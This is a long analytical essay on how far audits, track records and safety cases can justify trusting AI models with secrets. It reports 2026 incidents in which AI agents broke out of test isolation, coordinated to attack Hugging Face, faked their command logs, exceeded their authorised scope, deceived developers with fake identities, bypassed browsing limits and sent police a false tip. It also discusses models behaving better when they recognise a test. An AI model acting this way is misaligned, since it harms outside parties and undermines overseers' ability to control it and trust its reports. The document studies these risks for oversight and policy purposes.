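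| Chance that the audit catches a hidden aim | Remaining chance after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97% |
| 15% | 0.85% |
| 90% | 0.10% |

An audit as weak as the automated ones on the chocolate-loving model would barely change anyone's estimate. One that caught 90% of hidden aims would cut the risk by about nine tenths and be well worth doing. But nobody knows *c* for a real model. Researchers can measure it only on flaws they planted themselves, and a flaw that arose by accident or that an enemy carefully hid may be much harder to find. If the model also recognises the audit, *c* could be close to zero for the aims people most want to catch.

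Auditors can learn more by looking for something specific. The merging companies mainly need to know whether the model favours one of them, not all its possible goals. If the verdict stays the same when they swap the names on the accounts, they have good evidence against any bias that depends on the names. However, a back door that responds to something else in the accounts could still decide the result.

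## How much does a clean record prove?

An audit can miss a hidden aim, so the two merging companies might ask how the model has done in earlier deals. If it has judged a thousand real mergers with no known leak, that is some reassurance. Statistics can measure how much, but only if the next merger resembles the last thousand.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model leaks a secret in any one task. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a leak is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest leak rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

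(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, because a model with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. For a thousand clean mergers, the limit is 0.3%.

Showing that the leak rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a leak. No accountant will ever have a record that long, but even at a rate of one in a million, an AI service that handles a million requests a day would leak about once a day.

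| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this allows at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

At a million requests a day, running the number of trials in the last row takes three years. At any steady volume, an operator needs about three years without a leak to show that a service leaks less than once a year. A single leak raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator needs over 50% more trials to show the same thing.

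### Even odds of lasting as long again

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft electronics was less than one failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines whether running software and watching for failures could show that it met such a requirement.

They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about how often the software fails. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours is

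*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

By this formula, software that has run for a year without failing has even odds of lasting another year and a 10% chance of lasting another nine. An observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion.

An observer with good reasons to trust the software can be more confident than the test alone would justify. In a simple version of the model, those reasons count as *b* extra hours of clean running, and the chance of another *t* hours without failure after *t*₀ clean hours becomes (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). But if the observer wants even odds of another million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand, *b* has to be 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

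Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

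They found an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to find a fault that rare falls to 16 days. An AI that judges mergers is such a system, unlike a flight computer. The companies could run many copies in parallel and get through three million mock mergers much faster than real ones occur.

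But somebody would have to check three million verdicts, and the mock mergers would have to resemble the real one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. The cases also have to differ from one another, because ten thousand small variations on one invented merger are closer to one trial than to ten thousand.

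Fixing each leak as it comes to light helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command system whose developers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because the common faults had shown up first. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

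### A model that is honest until the stakes are high

All these calculations assume that the model is equally likely to fail on every task. That is reasonable for a careless model, but not for one that behaves differently when a secret is valuable enough.

Before they see any record, the companies might think there is a 90% chance that the model is always honest, a 9% chance that it is careless and leaks in one task out of a thousand, and a 1% chance that it is honest until the stakes are high. The model then completes 10,000 low-stakes tasks without a leak. To apply Bayes' rule, the companies multiply each starting probability by the chance that such a model would produce this record, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

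| Kind of model | Belief before | Chance of this clean record | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Careless | 9% | 0.0045% | under 0.001% |
| Honest until the stakes are high | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

The record all but rules out carelessness, which is useful. But both of the other models were certain to produce it, so it can't help the companies choose between them:

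odds after = odds before × (100% / 100%) = 90 to 1.

A billion more low-stakes tasks would leave these odds at 90 to 1. The chance that the model is waiting for a better opportunity has even risen, from 1% to 1.1%, because the clean record has ruled out one of the innocent explanations for its future mistakes.

A record of keeping grave secrets would be much better evidence. If the third model would betray half the grave secrets it received, and every betrayal came to light, ten grave secrets with no known betrayal would raise the odds to about 92,000 to 1. If only a tenth of betrayals came to light, the same record would raise the odds to just 150 to 1. Either way, someone would have to put ten grave secrets at risk to get this evidence.

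A model might keep minor secrets while waiting for one valuable enough to leak. Owners can reduce this risk by raising the stakes gradually. A model that has kept many secrets worth $10 million is probably not waiting for one worth $1 million, though it could be waiting for one worth $1 billion. Owners can also test the model with fake high-stakes secrets, which do no harm if leaked, but a model that recognises the test may treat them as low-stakes.

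The theory that a model might handle ordinary secrets well but misbehave with a valuable one deserves more than a negligible probability, because a language model can recognise a valuable secret and researchers have already seen models behave differently according to circumstances. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less after being told that its task was part of a benchmark. A sceptic could object that anyone can invent a theory like this about anything, such as that a bridge is sound until a president crosses it, and that no amount of ordinary traffic would refute it. Engineers can safely ignore the bridge theory because a bridge has no way of recognising a president.

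The 1% in the example is still invented, and low-stakes work can't show whether the right figure is 10% or one in a million. Evidence for the figure has to come from elsewhere, such as how the developer trained the model or what auditors found inside it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation.

### Unnoticed leaks, new models and shared faults

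A record can also look clean because nobody noticed the leaks. If only a fraction *d* of leaks is noticed, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* × *d*). With three million apparently clean tasks and a 1% chance of noticing each leak, the limit is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. For trade secrets, *d* is plausibly low, because a company that loses a contract to a better-informed rival may think it was simply outbid.

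Developers can miss serious incidents even in their own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company found three and announced them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, it came across some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The company had the full transcript of the January break-in but didn't notice it for about seven months. The owner of a secret usually has less evidence to check, because they see only the model's answers.

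AI models are replaced so often that it is hard for one to build a long record. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 in less than a year. A popular model can handle billions of routine requests in that time, but if it judges only 20 mergers before it is replaced, all without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for mergers is about 14%. The parties could keep using the old model, but attackers would then have longer to study it.

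It is unclear how much an old model's record should count toward trust in its successor. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They also calculate that if we start with no opinion of a development method, and it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer that has produced five trustworthy models in a row would therefore have a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding with the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of estimate optimistic.

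Every copy of a model also has the same faults, so an attacker who finds wording that makes one copy reveal its secrets can use it against thousands of customers the same day. A year without leaks shows that attackers hadn't found such wording or hadn't used it noticeably, but it gives little idea of what will happen once they find it and use it widely.

Having a different model check the first one's output helps less than people might expect, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one case in a hundred is hard, and each model misses a random half of the hard cases and no others. Each then misses 0.5% of all cases. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same case 0.0025% of the time. Instead, they both miss it 0.25% of the time, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using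 several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

### Why Waymo's record is better evidence

Driverless cars show what a persuasive track record looks like. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

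Waymo did the analysis itself, but a crash that injures someone is hard to hide, and police and insurers often keep their own records. Such crashes also happen often enough to be counted, so the comparison doesn't depend on a rate of zero. The cars built up their record on the kind of streets where people will use them next, among pedestrians who aren't trying to cause crashes.

Even this record would contain too few crashes of the rarest kinds for a useful comparison. If one kind happened only once in 100 million miles, 300 million miles would contain about three on average.

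An AI assistant's everyday tact is the best parallel with driving. If an assistant keeps mentioning colleagues' illnesses in emails, some recipients will complain, and their employer can count the complaints. When an assistant holds a list of informants, there are few past cases to count, a theft may leave no trace, and the thief chooses when to try. The assistant's record with ordinary emails is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle that list.

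### What happened in 2026

The record of leading models in 2026 is far from clean. The worst known incident arose from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. Two weeks later, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later dealt with an outage of the store didn't know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the store in early July, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

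Researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 10 July, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers.

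The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Many had an impossible task and had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI adds that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Nobody can be sure of undoing that leak. Other agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, though OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data.

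Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, nine days after the agents found the credentials and 68 days after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

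The incident also shows why a clean record can mislead. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A long clean record on solvable tasks would have given little warning of the incident, even though the agents weren't waiting for a chance to betray anyone.

The agents also did not fail independently. Of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, and a few refused. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Counting the 533 as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence they provide.

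A track record is weak evidence if the model can edit the logs behind it. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents had faked part of the record of their own commands. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. But METR can't rule out better-hidden cases, partly because it had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material.

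OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the main model involved, paused some training and isolated its test computers more thoroughly. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most serious kind, staff must stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

Anthropic's four break-ins happened because a partner's testing system was connected to the internet by mistake, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now runs software that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

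In August, the UK AI Security Institute published its report on unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes a model creating fake identities and trying to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Anthropic notes that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. For anyone with secrets to protect, this last kind is the most worrying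 of the four.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and describes their effects as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

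### Few incidents among many uses

Defenders of current models can fairly reply that these incidents are very rare compared with all the work the models do, though the rate depends on which work one counts.

| Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Anthropic break-ins | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |
| 3 Anthropic break-ins | 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed possible | 1 in 47,000 |
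| 9 test runs with unauthorised actions | 43 runs of Mythos 5 with internet access | about 1 in 5 |

These rates are rough, because one incident can involve several transcripts and the actions weren't equally serious. But they differ enormously because most tasks give a model neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything. The first row is reassuring for a person who wants help with a letter, but the other two are more relevant to a company that gives an agent a difficult task and access to its network.

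The reply is stronger for finished products because these incidents happened in tests with the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make its model over a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. The risk to an ordinary customer is therefore much lower than in the tests.

A low rate can still mean many leaks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002% of the model's responses (fewer than one in 500,000). At a million responses a day, that would allow almost two such transfers daily, plus any that the monitor missed. The public list of incidents is also incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*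 reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

Owners can learn something from incidents that they can't learn from clean low-stakes work, because a single confirmed betrayal would disprove the claim that a model is always honest. So far, the 2026 incidents mostly look like recklessness in pursuit of a task. Developers can reduce recklessness by finding cases and training against them. A growing record would show whether this had worked, but not whether a model that was no longer reckless would also keep a secret it had some reason to betray.

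## What evidence would be adequate, and who decides?

A long clean record can rule out a careless model but not one waiting for a better opportunity, and tests and audits also have gaps. Anyone deciding whether to give an AI a secret therefore has to combine several kinds of imperfect evidence. Engineers of other dangerous systems do this in a document called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for high-rise buildings now use safety cases too.

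### Claims and the doubts that defeat them

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use in a particular setting, such as "For the next six months, this assistant will not send our customer list to anyone outside the company." "This model is safe" is too vague to check. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as that the assistant can email only the addresses on an approved list, and that the software enforcing the list works. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as inspected code or test results.

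A safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat it, which specialists call defeaters. For example, an approved address might belong to someone who has since joined a rival. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a worked example about an advanced AI. One is that the AI may use strategies no human would think of, so a comparison with human abilities may understate the risk. Another is that the case sets a target risk of 1 in 10,000 without deriving that number or assessing how much confidence it deserves. According to the paper, an open defeater isn't evidence that the case will fail.

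Both omissions would matter for secrets. A company could set a target by comparing what it stands to gain and lose. If an assistant saves $500,000 a year and a leak would cost $50 million, using it makes financial sense only if the chance of a leak is below 1% a year. That calculation ignores harm to anyone else, so a hospital that set its target for patient records this way would accept too high a risk of a leak.

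Confidence matters because the argument itself may be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a leak at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 11 times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so more evidence for the original number would help much less than a hostile expert looking for mistakes.

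### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments for an AI's safety into four kinds. The paper is about catastrophes, but the same arguments apply to trusting an AI with secrets.

An inability argument is the claim that the AI couldn't do the harm even if nothing restrained it. Testers work out how the AI might do the harm, set it tasks that require the same skills, and train it to do those tasks. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This kind of argument is rarely useful for secrets, because any model that can read a document and write a sentence can repeat what it has read.

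A control argument is a claim that restrictions on the AI, such as limited permissions or a monitor, prevent it from doing the harm. Testers assume that the AI may be hostile, so they look for the best way past the restrictions.

A developer making a trustworthiness argument claims that the AI could do the harm but won't. Clymer and colleagues see two main difficulties. Rare inputs may trigger terrible behaviour that the tests missed, and real use may differ from the tests, for instance because millions of users try harder to break the model than a few testers did. A developer could respond with evidence that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that its internal workings represent its actions as harmless. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought that either kind of evidence would probably require fundamental research advances.

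Finally, a deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser to vouch for another AI, much as a regulator relies on human experts. Someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy, so the argument helps only if the adviser is easier to check than the AI it vouches for.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as AI becomes more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why the first two should eventually fail. Both require the AI's abilities to stay below some threshold, and a control argument usually assumes that the testers can think of attacks at least as good as the AI's own. That assumption is hard to justify once the AI is comparable to human experts, and models that find weaknesses in widely used cryptography already make it harder to defend.

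But some restrictions don't depend on how clever the testers are. A strict limit on the output holds however capable the model is, provided the designer has closed the side channels. So a control argument can still work for a very capable model if its job is narrow enough.

### The same model in two jobs

Suppose a chemical company has a secret recipe, and a regulator wants to know whether it contains a banned solvent. A model reads the recipe inside a sealed enclosure and answers "yes" or "no" once. The company is impressed and starts using the same model as a purchasing agent. For six months, the model negotiates with suppliers and has access to the company's email, recipes and contracts.

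| What the safety case must show | Evidence for the solvent check | Evidence for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The output reveals little | A count of the possible replies, including errors and delays | No useful limit, because the agent writes free text every day |
| Nobody can read the secret from the machine | Attestation, inspected code and a guarded building | The same, for every mailbox, log and backup that the agent uses |
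| Outsiders can't steer the model | A fixed question and a search for instructions hidden in the recipe | Tests of repeated attacks on the company's own set-up |
| The model judges well | Tests on recipes with known answers | Tests of who may know what, based on the company's real relationships |
| The model has no hidden aim | Needed for a fair verdict, but hardly for secrecy | Needed for both, and no current method can show it |
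| The secret is gone afterwards | Proof that the approved program stores nothing | A search for copies in notes, logs and sent messages |

For the solvent check, the company can make a strong case that its recipe will stay secret. The main remaining doubts concern the hardware, and the company can reduce them by keeping the machine in a room that both sides guard. The regulator has a harder problem, because a hidden instruction or a back door could still make the model output "no". The regulator might accept this risk if it can also test samples of the finished product.

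The purchasing agent needs a much stronger case. Suppose it sends 200 messages a day, or 36,000 over 180 days, and the company will accept a 1% chance of at least one serious leak. If *p* is the chance of a leak in each message, and the chances are independent, the company needs

(1 − *p*)^36,000 ≥ 0.99,

so *p* must be no more than about 1 in 3.6 million. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take almost 11 million clean trials that resembled the real work. The company would also have to repeat much of the testing if the developer replaced the model halfway through.

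Even if the agent's messages revealed nothing secret, that wouldn't rule out a leak through its actions. If the agent suddenly orders ten tonnes of an unusual solvent, the supplier can guess that the solvent is in the recipe.

The company can make it easier to justify trusting the agent by giving it a narrower job. An agent that buys paint for the offices doesn't need the recipes, and a purchasing manager could approve any unusual order. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, but the company then has to show that ordinary software works or that a person is paying attention, rather than that the agent has good character. Some gaps would remain. For example, a manager who approves 200 messages a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

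### What aviation asks for

Passengers rely on flight software without knowing who wrote it. Since testing alone can't show that the software is reliable enough, aviation authorities also require evidence of how engineers built it, and can refuse to certify an aircraft without that evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers must link each requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that check it. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

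Suppose a program may release a document only if the user has clearance, the document is active and no alarm is sounding. Four tests are enough to show that it follows this rule. In one, all three conditions hold and the program releases the document. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the program refuses. If a programmer forgot to check for the alarm, the test with the alarm sounding will expose the mistake.

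A neural network can't meaningfully meet these demands. Nobody can point to the weights that implement "don't let suppliers guess the recipe". Measuring how much of the code the tests run wouldn't help either, because one ordinary prompt runs nearly all the code that does the model's arithmetic. The model's discretion depends on its billions of weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

High-assurance security software may have to meet an even stricter standard, mathematical proof. Engineers have proved that seL4, an operating-system core whose original version had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification. To prove the same of the purchasing agent, somebody would first have to specify exactly who may learn what in every situation, and the company's managers probably couldn't agree on that.

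Arms control relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable measurement for predicting whether an AI will behave harmfully, and that methods of looking inside models don't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

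Still, an AI system can meet some of the usual demands. Its operator can record exactly which version is running, hire independent testers, report incidents and seek new approval after every change. The filter, the query counter and the permission checks around the model are ordinary software, so engineers can build them to aviation standards if someone is willing to pay. These parts provide most of the protection for the recipe in the solvent check, but much less of the protection in the purchasing agent's case.

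Aviation also requires more severe outcomes to be less likely, using the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk matrix of five levels of likelihood and five of severity. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI. By that standard, evidence good enough to trust an AI with a price list may be far too weak to trust it with a list of informants. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Auditors would keep investigating after approval and revoke it if the safety case no longer held.

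### Who judges in 2026

No body has the power over AI models that aviation authorities have over aircraft. Several arrangements cover parts of the job.

| Arrangement | Who judges | On what evidence | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' risk reports | The developer | Its own tests, audits and incident records | Complete, over its own models |
| Outside tests and reviews | Groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Their own tests and whatever access the developer allows | None, but they can publish criticism |
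| US vetting framework | Federal agencies, with the head of the NSA deciding which models it covers | Classified tests of hacking ability and early access to models | None under the order that created it, though the government has blocked models by other means |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | An independent auditor hired by the developer | The developer's records and internal controls | None over a release, but the state can seek fines |

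A developer knows the most about its model and can decide not to release it, but it loses money by holding it back. Anthropic's risk reports show that a developer will sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions, since in September the company raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment. But readers can't check tests that the company hasn't described.

Outside tests can correct a developer's account of its own model. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test built after the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the same model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security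 reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had said were real. OpenAI had already released the model, so the results could be used to warn customers but not to delay the launch.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that these tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported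 what it had done.

Both results would matter to the chemical company. An agent that exceeds its authority might open the recipe when it only needed a price list, and one that gives false reports might not admit having opened it. The decision also shows that alignment tests can stop a release, even though a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because recognising a test is unlikely to make a model behave worse.

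Jackson credits OpenAI with acting against its commercial interests just before a major company event, but argues that no private company should make this decision. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a rival under the same pressure might release a similar model. Jackson also points out that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, so a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

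The best argument for letting OpenAI decide is that it had the evidence and an outside regulator might not have had it. A regulator that saw only a summary would probably have been slower and no better informed. But this is a reason to give regulators the evidence rather than leave the whole decision with the company. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model while working on these failings, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

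### A secret test of AI models

In the United States, the federal government has begun to examine models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order says it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence.

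The government soon showed that it could block a release anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser whom PYMNTS quotes, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based".

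Around 1 August, officials finished the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, but they haven't published it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The first release of documents was 132 pages long, with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October, the government said it would withhold another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the withheld records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners had clearance for early access.

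The government argues that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security, and that the names of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these companies have read the framework, while most open-source developers haven't.

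The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model on them and an attacker might learn from them. The customer lists are sensitive too. It is harder to see why the government must hide every rule about who makes a decision and how a company can challenge it. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because of its test results or because they dislike its developer.

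Secrecy could also hinder other examiners. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose the early access that makes its tests most useful.

Even with publication, the framework's test would not measure whether a model will keep a client's secrets. The order calls for a measure of how well a model can attack computers, and a model that does this poorly could still readily disclose confidential information.

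### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), it covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a qualified auditor every year, and the auditor must be free of specified conflicts of interest. The auditor must also have access to all necessary materials, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The auditor reports on whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, how good its internal controls are and what it should improve.

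Outside audits are a real improvement on letting companies assess themselves. If a developer promises to investigate every suspected leak of its model weights, an auditor can check whether it did. But the developer writes much of the framework that the auditor checks it against. The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires developers to review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide whether to release a model, which leaves the decision with them. It also concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a model that leaked the terms of a merger might fall outside the audit.

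The company may remove trade secrets and security details from the report before publishing a copy. DLA Piper says that the company also sends state officials the redacted version, and that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full one. The company must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might still obtain it.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A first fine would be less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the audit rule covers. Developers may therefore worry more about bad publicity, if the published copy contains enough to embarrass them.

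### Examiners have secrets too

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is trustworthy has to see a lot that the developer wants to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the auditor may need a version without safeguards, which shows what the model is capable of, and access to its internal activity, which allows more powerful tests. The auditor may also need the training data, which can show whether the model has a skill or only remembers an example. When GPT-4 drew a unicorn in computer code, for instance, the drawing impressed people less if they suspected that the training data contained many similar drawings of animals.

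The auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one customers will get, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more obliging one. The developer, in turn, has good reasons to guard the model's weights. They may have cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and someone who stole a version without safeguards could use it for crime.

Examiners also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If they run the questions through the developer's own service, the developer could record them and train the next model to pass. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge can also contain dangerous information.

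Bucknall and colleagues define the problem with sets. Let *P*_D be what the developer wants to keep private and *R*_E what the examiner requires from the developer. Let *P*_E and *R*_D be the same for the examiner's secrets and the developer's requirements. They have a mutual privacy problem if

*P*_D ∩ *R*_E ≠ ∅ and *P*_E ∩ *R*_D ≠ ∅,

where ∩ means the items that two sets share and ∅ is an empty set. In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements do too little about this, particularly for the examiner's privacy.

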